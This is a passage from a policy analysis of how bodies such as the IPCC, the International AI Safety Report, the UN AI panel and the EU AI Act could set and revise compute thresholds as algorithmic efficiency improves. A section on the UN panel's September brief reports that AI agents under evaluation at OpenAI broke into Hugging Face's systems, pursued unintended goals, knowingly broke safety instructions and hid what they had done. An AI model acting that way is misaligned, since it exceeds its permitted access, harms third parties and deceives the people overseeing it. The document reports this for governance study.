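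Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a useful term that gives Apollo the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Within three weeks, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, as Faisal reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but they know to take the dispute into account when they read Apollo's eventual findings.

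### Errors in public estimates of compute

Secrecy about compute also affects the published estimates of g. Kaplan wrote in December that public estimates of the training compute of Anthropic's models had typically been too high. If outsiders overestimate the compute used to train recent models, they will underestimate how much efficiency has improved.

Suppose a capability took 10^26 FLOP in 2024, and a company reached it in 2026 with 10^25. Efficiency improved tenfold in two years, so g was about 3.2. If outsiders believe the newer model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, they will infer only a twofold improvement and put g at about 1.4. A cap that fell by a factor of 1.4 a year would be five times too high after two years. The error would cancel out if outsiders had overestimated the older model's compute by the same factor, but nobody can check this without figures for individual models.

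### Whether governments would approve a number they could not inspect

In an IPCC approval session, authors can answer an objection by pointing to a chapter and the studies it cites. Authors relying on redacted evidence could only say that they had seen something convincing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

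A treaty body could appoint cleared reviewers to see the companies' records and publish only their conclusions. Governments accept something similar for nuclear material, where inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency see commercially sensitive details of civil plants and a state may refuse a particular inspector. But those inspectors mainly check whether a state has diverted material, while reviewers of a compute cap would produce an estimate that changed everyone's limit. The American government would be reluctant to let reviewers chosen by China read OpenAI's training records, and China would probably feel the same about its own companies. A government might approve the number if a reviewer it trusted had seen the evidence, but would be much less likely to if every reviewer came from a rival country or depended on the companies for future access.

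Companies could instead publish totals and averages that hide the details. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three such measures: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee a company's agents, and how the company allocates compute. Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve in response to OpenAI's, which suggests that companies may find disclosure easier when their rivals disclose too.

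Outsiders cannot tell whether a published aggregate is correct. METR did not verify how Anthropic divides its compute, for example. Industry totals also protect secrets poorly when few companies contribute. If there are only two, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. Governments might accept unverified aggregates as a basis for a reporting threshold, but any government that disliked a cap based on them could easily justify rejecting it because the figures were unverified.

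Mandatory reporting would give a secretariat comparable figures from every developer. The secretariat would need the compute, dates and standard test results for each large training run, but not the methods. Developers would also have to use common definitions. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition of capabilities work that still holds when companies relabel what they do. Developers that wanted a looser cap could make g look smaller by reporting poor test results, so someone would have to rerun the tests. A secretariat holding every company's figures would also be an obvious target for spies.

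Of the three, mandatory reporting is the most likely to win approval, provided cleared reviewers check the reports. Governments could approve the method for calculating g in advance and test it on invented data. The secretariat would publish each new value with its range, and release the underlying figures after two years, when they would be less useful to competitors. Anyone could then recalculate the old values, so a government that suspected bias could eventually prove it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar mixture of independent evaluation and tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of information.

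Governments would still have to approve the newest value partly on trust, and some would have to rely on trust more than others. Mowshowitz has urged the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full report. If Congress did so, American officials would know things about g that other delegations could not. Countries with no AI companies to subpoena would have good reason to insist on choosing some of the cleared reviewers.

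## Two AI science panels without line-by-line approval

Whoever estimates algorithmic efficiency for a treaty will have to weigh mixed evidence and publish a conclusion that governments can use. Two bodies already do this for AI in general, and people often compare both with the IPCC. The International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has come out since 2024. The UN AI panel, which Bengio co-chairs, published its first findings in July 2026. Governments do not approve either body's text. Both bodies have worked far faster than the IPCC, but no government has had to agree to their findings.

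### Who controls the International AI Safety Report

The British government announced the report in November 2023 at the AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park, with the backing of the governments that attended. It chose Bengio as chair and said practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired the report's guiding principles. But the report's rules give governments much less power than the IPCC's do.

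The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules under which the chair appoints the writers and has the final say on the report's scope and wording. Each participating government nominates one adviser. The advisers comment on drafts and meet at least twice while the writers work on a report. The chair seeks agreement among the advisers but decides alone if there is none. An adviser who still objects can have the dissent noted in a footnote or an appendix.

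Ireland's adviser used this right in the 2024 interim report, recording a concern that its tone was "excessively negative". The example comes from *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Oxford University and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In an IPCC plenary, a complaint about tone could have held up the text for hours.

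The writers also have more freedom than IPCC authors in what evidence they use. The founding rules allow some sources that have not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast. For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts. A full draft then went to the government advisers, a group of senior scientists, civil society organisations and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers decided which comments to act on.

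The British government still has a large part in the process. Pouget and colleagues point out that it wrote the original procedures without the other governments. Its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and the UK government (2025) has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the report has a long-term international host. This arrangement has worked for a non-binding report, but if the same team proposed a compute cap, China might well object that a rival's security institute had organised the work.

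### Editions and updates

The table gives the date of each publication. The first two dates come from the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*.

| Publication | Date | Time since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 6 months after the summit |
| First full edition | January 2025 | 8 months |
| First update, on capabilities | October 2025 | About 9 months |
| Second update, on safeguards | November 2025 | 1 month |
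| Second full edition | February 2026 | About 3 months |

The updates were an addition to the original plan. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained in the foreword to the October update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that AI was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep up. By then the best models could solve over 60% of the problems in a standard set of real programming tasks, compared with about 40% in late 2024.

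The updates shortened the longest wait between publications from the year between full editions to about nine months. With g = 3, a cap would therefore loosen by a factor of about 2.3 during that wait, instead of 3. The evidence was also more recent than in an IPCC report. The October update included test results from August, whereas the IPCC's report on 1.5°C was approved nearly five months after its literature cut-off.

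Each update was short because it covered only part of the subject. Bengio and colleagues limited the November update to technical safeguards and risk management. An estimate of g is even narrower, so it would suit this format well.

The 2026 edition already includes a range for g of 2 to 6 a year. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study with the same range, was in the report's writing group. The government advisers could comment on the range, but their governments did not have to accept it. A treaty negotiator who found it inconvenient could ignore it without contradicting anything their government had signed.

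### Which governments backed the 2026 edition

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes its advisers as nominees of "over 30 countries and international organisations". The list contains 29 countries, along with the EU, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) and the UN:

- **Europe:** France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the UK
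- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
- **Middle East:** Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- **Americas:** Brazil, Canada, Chile and Mexico
- **Africa:** Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda

The United States supported the 2025 edition but is missing from this one. Bengio confirmed that the US government commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. Its reasons are unclear. The October and November 2025 updates still listed 30 nominating countries, so the change probably came late.

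The 29 backers each did little more than nominate someone who gave technical feedback. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. British and Indian ministers went further by writing forewords. The UK government also expected advisers to promote the findings in their own countries, but an adviser's support does not commit a ministry to the findings.

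### How governments created the UN AI panel

In September 2024, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a declaration on digital cooperation, to create a scientific panel on AI. They took another 11 months to settle its terms. The first draft, in March 2025, proposed two tiers, with 40 advisers elected by the General Assembly and 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General. Negotiators had reached a fourth revision, the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), by 17 July. On 26 August the Assembly adopted the final version, resolution A/RES/79/325, without a vote.

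The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) replaced the two tiers with a single panel of 40 people, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and may add short thematic briefs. The co-chairs present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others, and can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. The panel's remit excludes military AI. A body reviewing a compute cap could hardly accept that restriction, since a large training run adds to the danger whoever pays for it.

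The resolution gives governments no part in reviewing or approving the text. Governments had argued about this, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a June 2026 analysis by Tony Oweke. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He writes that the bloc wanted a light link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, and a bigger role in nominating experts, while richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

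These positions make sense because a country with many AI researchers can expect independent experts to include people who share its outlook, while a country with few has more to gain from a formal say. They are still nearly the reverse of what the IPCC might lead one to expect, since the countries that supply most of its authors have also lived with government approval for decades. The bloc got one concession in the final text, a requirement that the Secretary-General give "due consideration" to governments' nominations.

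### Selection and the vote of February 2026

The UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries between 25 September and 31 October 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. That was about 65 applications for each place, compared with fewer than six for each author's place in the IPCC's current assessment. Anyone could apply, so an inactive ministry could not keep a country's experts out, whereas an inactive IPCC focal point sometimes can.

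The Secretary-General announced 40 names on 4 February 2026, and the General Assembly voted on the whole list eight days later. Appointment took 20 weeks from the opening of the call, slightly longer than the IPCC's call and selection in 2025. But the UN AI panel has to do this only once every three years, not for each report.

The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour alongside China and Russia (The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*). Of the Assembly's 193 members, 72 neither voted nor abstained.

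The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. This was a change from the August meeting. The UN's record shows that the United States demanded a vote on another resolution that day but let the one creating the panel pass.

Ukraine supported the panel and objected only to the expert nominated by Russia, citing links to Russian institutions and a state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, Ukraine could not reject one person without withholding support from the rest. An AI body with power over a cap would face many more objections of this kind. Voting on each name would let governments address these objections, but it would also let a majority reject experts it disliked.

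### The members and their employers

Governments agreed more readily that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. Oweke doubts that it can be, because four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones. Based on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*, the four appear to be Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce.

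The list gives the countries of the four members from companies as Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy, so none of them counts as American. The limit of two members per nationality or affiliation doesn't restrict an industry's share, and four people from four companies easily comply with it.

Similarly, six members work mainly at American universities, but only two of them are listed under the United States. The other four are counted under Iran, Latvia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal. As with the IPCC's authors, the geographical balance would look weaker if members were counted by where they work.

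Members have to disclose conflicts of interest before appointment and throughout their term, but the resolution doesn't say when a conflict should keep a member from working on a subject. That may be tolerable for a general report on AI. But if the panel estimated g for a cap, an employee of Google DeepMind would be helping to decide how much compute Google could use.

Expertise is a separate problem, because none of the panel's members was a lead author on the estimates of g described earlier. The resolution allows the panel to consult those researchers informally, but it would then have to decide how much to rely on people its disclosure rules don't cover.

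### Working without rules of procedure

The IPCC's member governments wrote detailed rules for choosing authors, reviewing drafts and handling disagreement. UN members could not agree on similar rules for the AI panel and, in Oweke's account, settled for a vague resolution because it could pass. The two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore had to work out the procedures themselves, for 40 people who meet mostly online, most of them with little UN experience.

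On the day of the appointments, the British representative urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they decided.

For example, suppose 25 members think the best value of g is 3 and 15 think it is 6. The panel could publish the majority's figure, both figures or a range, and each choice implies a different cap. If the members choose the rule for what to publish after they know the split, the losing side can reasonably suspect that someone chose it to get the result. The IPCC's rules are slow to change, but they are in place before a disagreement starts.

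Oweke also describes an attempt to limit the UN bureaucracy's influence on the panel. Governments did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat alone, and asked for help from across the UN system. The office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies. The secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the panel's findings do not need UN approval.

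Funding could become a weakness. The resolution provides for secretariat support within existing budgets and invites voluntary contributions from governments, foundations and companies. The UN must make those contributions public. A review body for a compute cap would need to refuse company money, because a regulated developer's rivals would not accept its donation even if it were disclosed.

### The reports of July and September 2026

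The members met for the first time on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. They published a preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on the economy, human rights and children. Its main warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Bengio said, "AI capabilities are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt" (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

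The first thematic brief followed on 21 September. It covered an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) dates the attack to July, about two months before the brief appeared.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that this incident met all three conditions researchers had long named for losing control of an AI system: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allowed it to do so. The incident clearly showed that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but the panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions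 and hide what they have done.

The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, and it separated what had happened from what might happen with more capable agents. It published the brief as an "advance unedited version", in time for the yearly gathering of world leaders in New York. Oweke had noted in June that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Two months is about as long as the minimum comment periods for an IPCC Technical Paper, not counting the time for writing.

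The panel gained an audience because it worked quickly. Two days after the release, Bengio told the UN Security Council that recent AI agents had acted dangerously and against instructions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). The Council's willingness to listen shows that it was interested in the subject, but doesn't show that it agreed with the findings.

### Proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

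In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues had instead recommended two reports, because they thought no single process could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to governments everywhere. Bringing in more countries slows the work, and insisting on peer-reviewed research excludes the newest information, much of which companies hold.

The UN would produce one report over several years, with governments and scientists writing it together, much as in the IPCC. It would cover AI's benefits as well as its risks, since many governments care more about missing out on the technology than about its dangers. Independent scientists would write the other report at least once a year, covering only risks from the most advanced systems. Governments might endorse the questions it addresses but would have no say in its findings. The UN could formally request the scientists' report as an input to its own, but neither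 report would have to wait for the other.

Pouget and colleagues also considered a model close to the AI panel the UN later created. The UN's committee on the effects of atomic radiation consists of scientists. Governments supply data and review drafts but don't approve them, and the General Assembly acknowledges the reports in resolutions. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions. In particular, they worried that a scientist-led UN report would dilute the material on risk and still fail to win governments' commitment.

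The worry about dilution looks overdone so far, given the September brief. The point about commitment has held up better. Governments now have two expert-led reports but no slower one that they helped write. Bengio leads both reports, and two other members of the UN AI panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between reports with no people in common.

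Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, looked for a way to keep governments involved in a yearly report. Their submission, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, came during the negotiations over the resolution. It has a council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly, above a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to governments or industry. The approval process would work as follows:

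1. The experts write the annual report, and their text stands unless the council changes it.
2. Any state on the council can add a footnote of dissent.
3. The council can amend the wording, but each amendment needs a two-thirds majority.
4. The council approves the whole report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds.

Under the Oxford rule, an amendment needs 27 votes when 40 states are voting. Opponents of the figures on income groups would have needed that many to delete them in Berlin in 2014, where they got them removed just by withholding their agreement. Keeping the text by default when states disagree would protect it better than appeals to scientific integrity.

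The rule has its own weaknesses. Oweke's bloc of 134 developing countries makes up about 69% of UN members. On a council with the same proportions, they would hold 28 seats, enough to rewrite any sentence if they voted together. They often don't, as the dispute over the IPCC's timetable showed. A group of 14 states could not amend the text, but it could withhold approval of the whole report and might use that threat to bargain over a paragraph.

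The greatest difficulty for a compute cap is that the United States and China would together have two votes out of 40. Morse and colleagues want the leading AI countries on the council by custom, because excluding them would damage its standing. But if either country added a dissenting footnote to the estimate of g, it would show publicly that one of the two governments whose support the cap most needs did not accept its basis.

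In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani proposes a consensus process led by scientists instead. Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who later joined the writing group of the 2026 Safety Report, separates producing evidence, bringing it together and forming a consensus about it. He considers the Safety Report the best available way to bring evidence together, but says nobody has a proper process for forming consensus. He would give that job to NeurIPS, a conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024.

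A report that brings evidence together can give a range for g, but to set a treaty's threshold, experts would still have to agree on one value, or at least on how to choose it. A large conference could test whether most specialists accept a proposed method. But NeurIPS depends heavily on industry funding, a conflict of interest that Bommasani acknowledges and thinks the conference can manage, and its endorsement would not secure any government's support.

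The existing bodies and the proposals compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Who settles the text | What one objecting government can do | Interval between reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments and authors, by consensus | Hold up a sentence of the summary | 5 to 8 years for a full set |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair | Have its adviser's dissent noted | 1 year, with updates |
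| UN AI panel | The 40 members | Comment when the co-chairs brief the General Assembly | 1 year, with briefs |
| Morse and colleagues | Experts, unless two-thirds of a council amend | Add a footnote | 1 year |
| Pouget and colleagues, UN report | Governments and scientists together | Much the same as in the IPCC | Several years |
| Pouget and colleagues, expert report | Independent scientists | Comment on the questions | 1 year or less |

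### What speed cost in commitment

The gain in speed is large. The IPCC took 34 months to answer the request for a report on 1.5°C. With g = 3, a cap left unrevised for that long would loosen by a factor of about 22. Over the two months that the UN AI panel needed for its brief, the cap would loosen by a factor of 1.2. This comparison slightly overstates the gain, because one recent incident is easier to assess than a rate of progress across the whole industry. But even the yearly reports are several times faster than an IPCC special report.

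Independence probably also preserved some of the content. The September brief is about one American company, which it names, and finds that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The American government could have objected during line-by-line approval.

It is harder to say how much commitment the two bodies gave up, because the American reaction does not fit the theory that approval wins governments' support. Between early January and mid-February 2026, the United States announced its withdrawal from the IPCC, stayed off the Safety Report and voted against the UN AI panel, whose members had not yet written anything. It could approve the IPCC's summaries line by line and still chose to leave, so the same power over the two AI bodies' work would probably not have won its support.

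Other governments' support is real, but it requires little of them. The 117 votes in February appointed people and endorsed no findings. In the debate, the EU asked for independence and scientific excellence, China wanted help for developing countries to be a "core issue", and Iran wanted their voices heard. A government could hold any of these views and still reject a particular estimate of g. China and Saudi Arabia, which have fought over wording in IPCC sessions, both nominated advisers to the Safety Report. They may value the science, but they also give up nothing by taking part.

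The faster bodies do not give negotiators statements that governments have already accepted. Negotiators in Glasgow had such a statement in the IPCC's figure for emissions by 2030. If the UN AI panel published a value of g, a government that disliked it could correctly call it the opinion of 40 individuals. Expert reports can still win acceptance by their quality. Pouget and colleagues give the example of the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change for the British government, which UN processes took up although it had no formal link to them. But the Stern Review influenced a debate and did not have to set a binding number.

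Developing countries have lost more than the United States has. They asked for a channel into the panel's work and instead got a well-balanced panel of 40 members. Their bloc told the Assembly in August 2025 that its "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations did not mean it had given up its priorities. If a cap were based on the panel's findings, these countries would have to obey it without having had a chance to question those findings before publication.

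Governments can still change or close the UN AI panel, although they can't alter its findings. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference during a review of the Global Digital Compact, due in 2027. A panel that had to publish an unwelcome value of g a few months before such a review would have a strong reason to be cautious, so a treaty body would need a mandate that lasts well beyond any single estimate.

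## Revising a compute threshold in law: the European Union's 10^25 figure

The two AI science panels can publish findings quickly, but those findings don't change legal limits. The European Union has put a compute threshold into law and made one institution, the European Commission, responsible for keeping it current. The Commission's changes to the figure take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects in time. But in December 2026 the figure was still the one legislators had agreed on in 2023.

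### What crossing 10^25 FLOP means

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its size, training data and number of users.

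The developer must then evaluate and secure the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the day the model crosses the threshold or the day the developer knows that it will.

A developer can contest the presumption in the same notification by showing that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects the developer to base this argument on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the argument fails, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. If the Commission has designated a model individually, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with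 new reasons.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

These exceptions make a badly placed threshold less harmful. The developer of a harmless model above the line can argue for an exemption, and the Commission can apply the rules to a dangerous model below it. The first exception would be hard to include in a compute cap, because a developer asking for permission to train a model would have no finished model to test.

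### How the Commission can change the figure

The Commission would change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure that amends limited parts of a law under a power the legislators have granted. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. It gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could justify a change. *Article 97* sets out the procedure:

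1. The Commission consults experts designated by each member state.
2. It adopts the delegated act and immediately notifies Parliament and the Council.
3. Either institution can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. It can do so sooner if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

Objecting to a delegated act is difficult because the EU's treaties require a majority of all members of Parliament, or at least 20 of the 27 governments in the Council that together represent at least 65% of the EU's population. Both institutions can only accept or reject the act as a whole, so a government can't bargain over one clause as delegates did in Berlin.

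IPCC approval needs active agreement from every government, whereas in the EU opponents of a new threshold have to assemble a majority before a deadline. Fifteen objecting governments would almost certainly stop a sentence in an IPCC plenary. In the Council they would be five short of the number needed to block a new threshold, which would become law unless Parliament objected.

A cap would still loosen during the objection period, by a factor of 1.3 over three months or 1.7 over six if g = 3. This is about as much as it would loosen during the IPCC's minimum comment periods. The Commission must also draft the act and consult national experts before the objection period begins.

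Parliament and the Council have other ways to restrain the Commission. They granted the power for five years from August 2024, and it renews automatically unless one of them objects. Either can also revoke it at any time, but this would not change any threshold already in force.

The rule that silence means adoption applies only after the Commission has acted. If the Commission does nothing, the old figure stays. The Act doesn't set a date for a review, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains that the Commission can decide when to use such powers if a law gives no date.

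### The scientific panel

The Act also created a panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Article 97 does not require the Commission to consult this panel before changing the threshold. The panel mainly works on individual models and on methods for evaluating them.

Experts applied directly through a public call. The call was open from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. The announcement came ten months after the duties on developers began to apply and 50 weeks after the call opened, compared with 20 weeks for the UN AI panel.

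The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the selection rules. Each country in the European Economic Area (the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) should have between one and three nationals on the panel, if enough qualified people apply. Nationals of these countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel. If two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender.

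The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists at least one member from every EU country and 11 from outside the area, including two Americans and one Chinese citizen. A global body could not copy those proportions. The panel's rules also count members by nationality rather than workplace, a weakness already seen in the IPCC's author lists.

The EU panel's rules on conflicts of interest are stricter than those of the UN AI panel, which allowed four employees of large technology companies to join. Members of the EU panel may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publish declarations of interest, which also cover relevant circumstances of close relatives. Because the rules bar only contracts that "could affect their independence", the Commission has some discretion over people whose organisations evaluate models under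 agreements with AI providers.

Excluding company staff costs the panel some inside knowledge, but it has a way to get company data:

- The member leading a task, called the rapporteur, needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 of the 60 members, to request information.
- The AI Office decides within two weeks of a complete request whether it is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account.
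- If the Office agrees, the Commission can demand the information from the company.
- Only the rapporteur and the other members assigned to the task, normally two, may see it, and only for a limited time.

This is a stronger position than METR had at Anthropic, where the company could refuse individual requests. But the other 57 members would have to trust what three colleagues told them, and the panel's published opinions must leave out confidential business information. The Office can also refuse access if it foresees a security risk. For an estimate of g, the EU has therefore moved control over the evidence from the company to a public authority without opening it to everyone.

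The panel can also send the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert, which needs a simple majority, or 31 votes. Under *Article 90*, the panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. The Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to investigate or close the case.

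An alert from the panel could lead the Commission to designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The panel could therefore respond to a sudden gain in efficiency before anyone revises the threshold, but only one model at a time. The panel could not change the threshold, even if all 60 members thought it was wrong.

### Whether the threshold should rise or fall

The two examples in Article 51 can justify opposite changes to the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because more models then exceed it.

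The right direction for a revision depends on the threshold's purpose. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission said the threshold is meant to single out the most advanced models as the state of the art evolves. Such a threshold has to follow the frontier, whereas a cap meant to hold capability constant has to follow g.

The difference grows quickly. Suppose the compute used for frontier models grows fourfold a year and g = 3. After two years, a threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP would have to rise to 1.6 × 10^26 to stay in the same place relative to the largest models, but fall to 1.1 × 10^24 to stay at the same capability. The first figure is 144 times the second, even though both come from the same forecasts.

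The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, brought in 15 outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025 to study how to apply the Act's rules on general-purpose models. One of the resulting studies, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. This advice does not represent the Commission's position. Jaime Sevilla, one of the study's four authors, had also worked on the 2024 estimate of g by Epoch AI and MIT.

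They wanted the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and thought 10^25 would catch many older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 were very uncertain, with intervals spanning 25 to 2,007 models. They also cared about the regulator's capacity. In July 2026 the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That would be more than one person per model if there were 25 models, but with 200 each person would have to cover five or six.

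Erben and colleagues acknowledged that algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold, but they would do so only as a last resort because a lower threshold would cover many old models. They preferred to deal with capable smaller models in other ways, such as individual designation. They also said their approach would be undermined if developers kept improving existing models with further training that uses little compute, or if efficiency started to improve faster than training compute grows. They saw no sign of the first and considered the second more pressing.

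The advice to raise the threshold looks doubtful now that Anthropic has disclosed how little compute most of its 2026 models used. A threshold of 10^26 would probably have excluded those models, some of them at the frontier, from the presumption, and the Commission would have had to designate them individually. This evidence comes from one company, and the result could depend on which computation the EU counts as training. But it suggests that a threshold can miss frontier models even when regulators set it with the frontier in mind.

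Erben and colleagues compared three ways of keeping the figure current:

- **An automatic link to the frontier.** The threshold could stay at a tenth of the largest known training run. This needs no negotiation, but it can miss gains in efficiency, and companies could time their disclosures to move the threshold.
- **Reviews at fixed intervals.** These leave time for consultation, but developers could plan their training runs and disclosures around them.
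- **Continuous assessment by a permanent body.** This responds fastest and builds up expertise, but developers have less certainty about the rules.

They leaned towards combining continuous assessment with the twice-yearly reviews. Because a large training run typically takes two to six months, they suggested that regulators publish an expected range for future thresholds. They also raised the possibility of the authorities paying for experiments on algorithmic efficiency, because most researchers can't afford to run them at frontier scale. An international body could use both ideas whether its threshold was rising or falling.

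### Why the figure was still 10^25 in December 2026

The Commission has considered changing the threshold since at least 2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that July that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision.

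In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis. By April the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months. Bertuzzi (2026) described the issue in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* as a test of whether the EU could keep up with the market while keeping its rules predictable.

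Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law meant to simplify the Act, but they did not change the 10^25 threshold. The Commission had preferred to keep the threshold separate from such reforms. As of early December, it does not appear to have proposed a delegated act to change the figure.

The Commission does not seem to have explained the delay publicly. It may have wanted to avoid changing the rules just as enforcement began. It also had reason to be cautious about raising the threshold after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Either raising or lowering it would be easy to criticise, because following the frontier conflicts with following capability. These explanations are guesses. Opposition from Parliament or the Council under Article 97 cannot be the direct cause, though, because neither has had a new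 figure to reject.

The EU's experience shows that a compute treaty must require someone to propose a figure every year, even if it is the existing one, as well as removing the veto at the end of the procedure. Requiring a revision only "when necessary" leaves too much to the judgement of an institution that may find it easier to wait.

### What a global body would lack

The EU's members had accepted a shared legal order long before they regulated AI. A majority of governments can bind the rest, an elected Parliament can reject what the Commission does, and EU courts can settle disputes. A government that loses an argument over the threshold is still bound by it, and leaving the EU to escape one number would do its country far more harm than leaving a compute treaty would.

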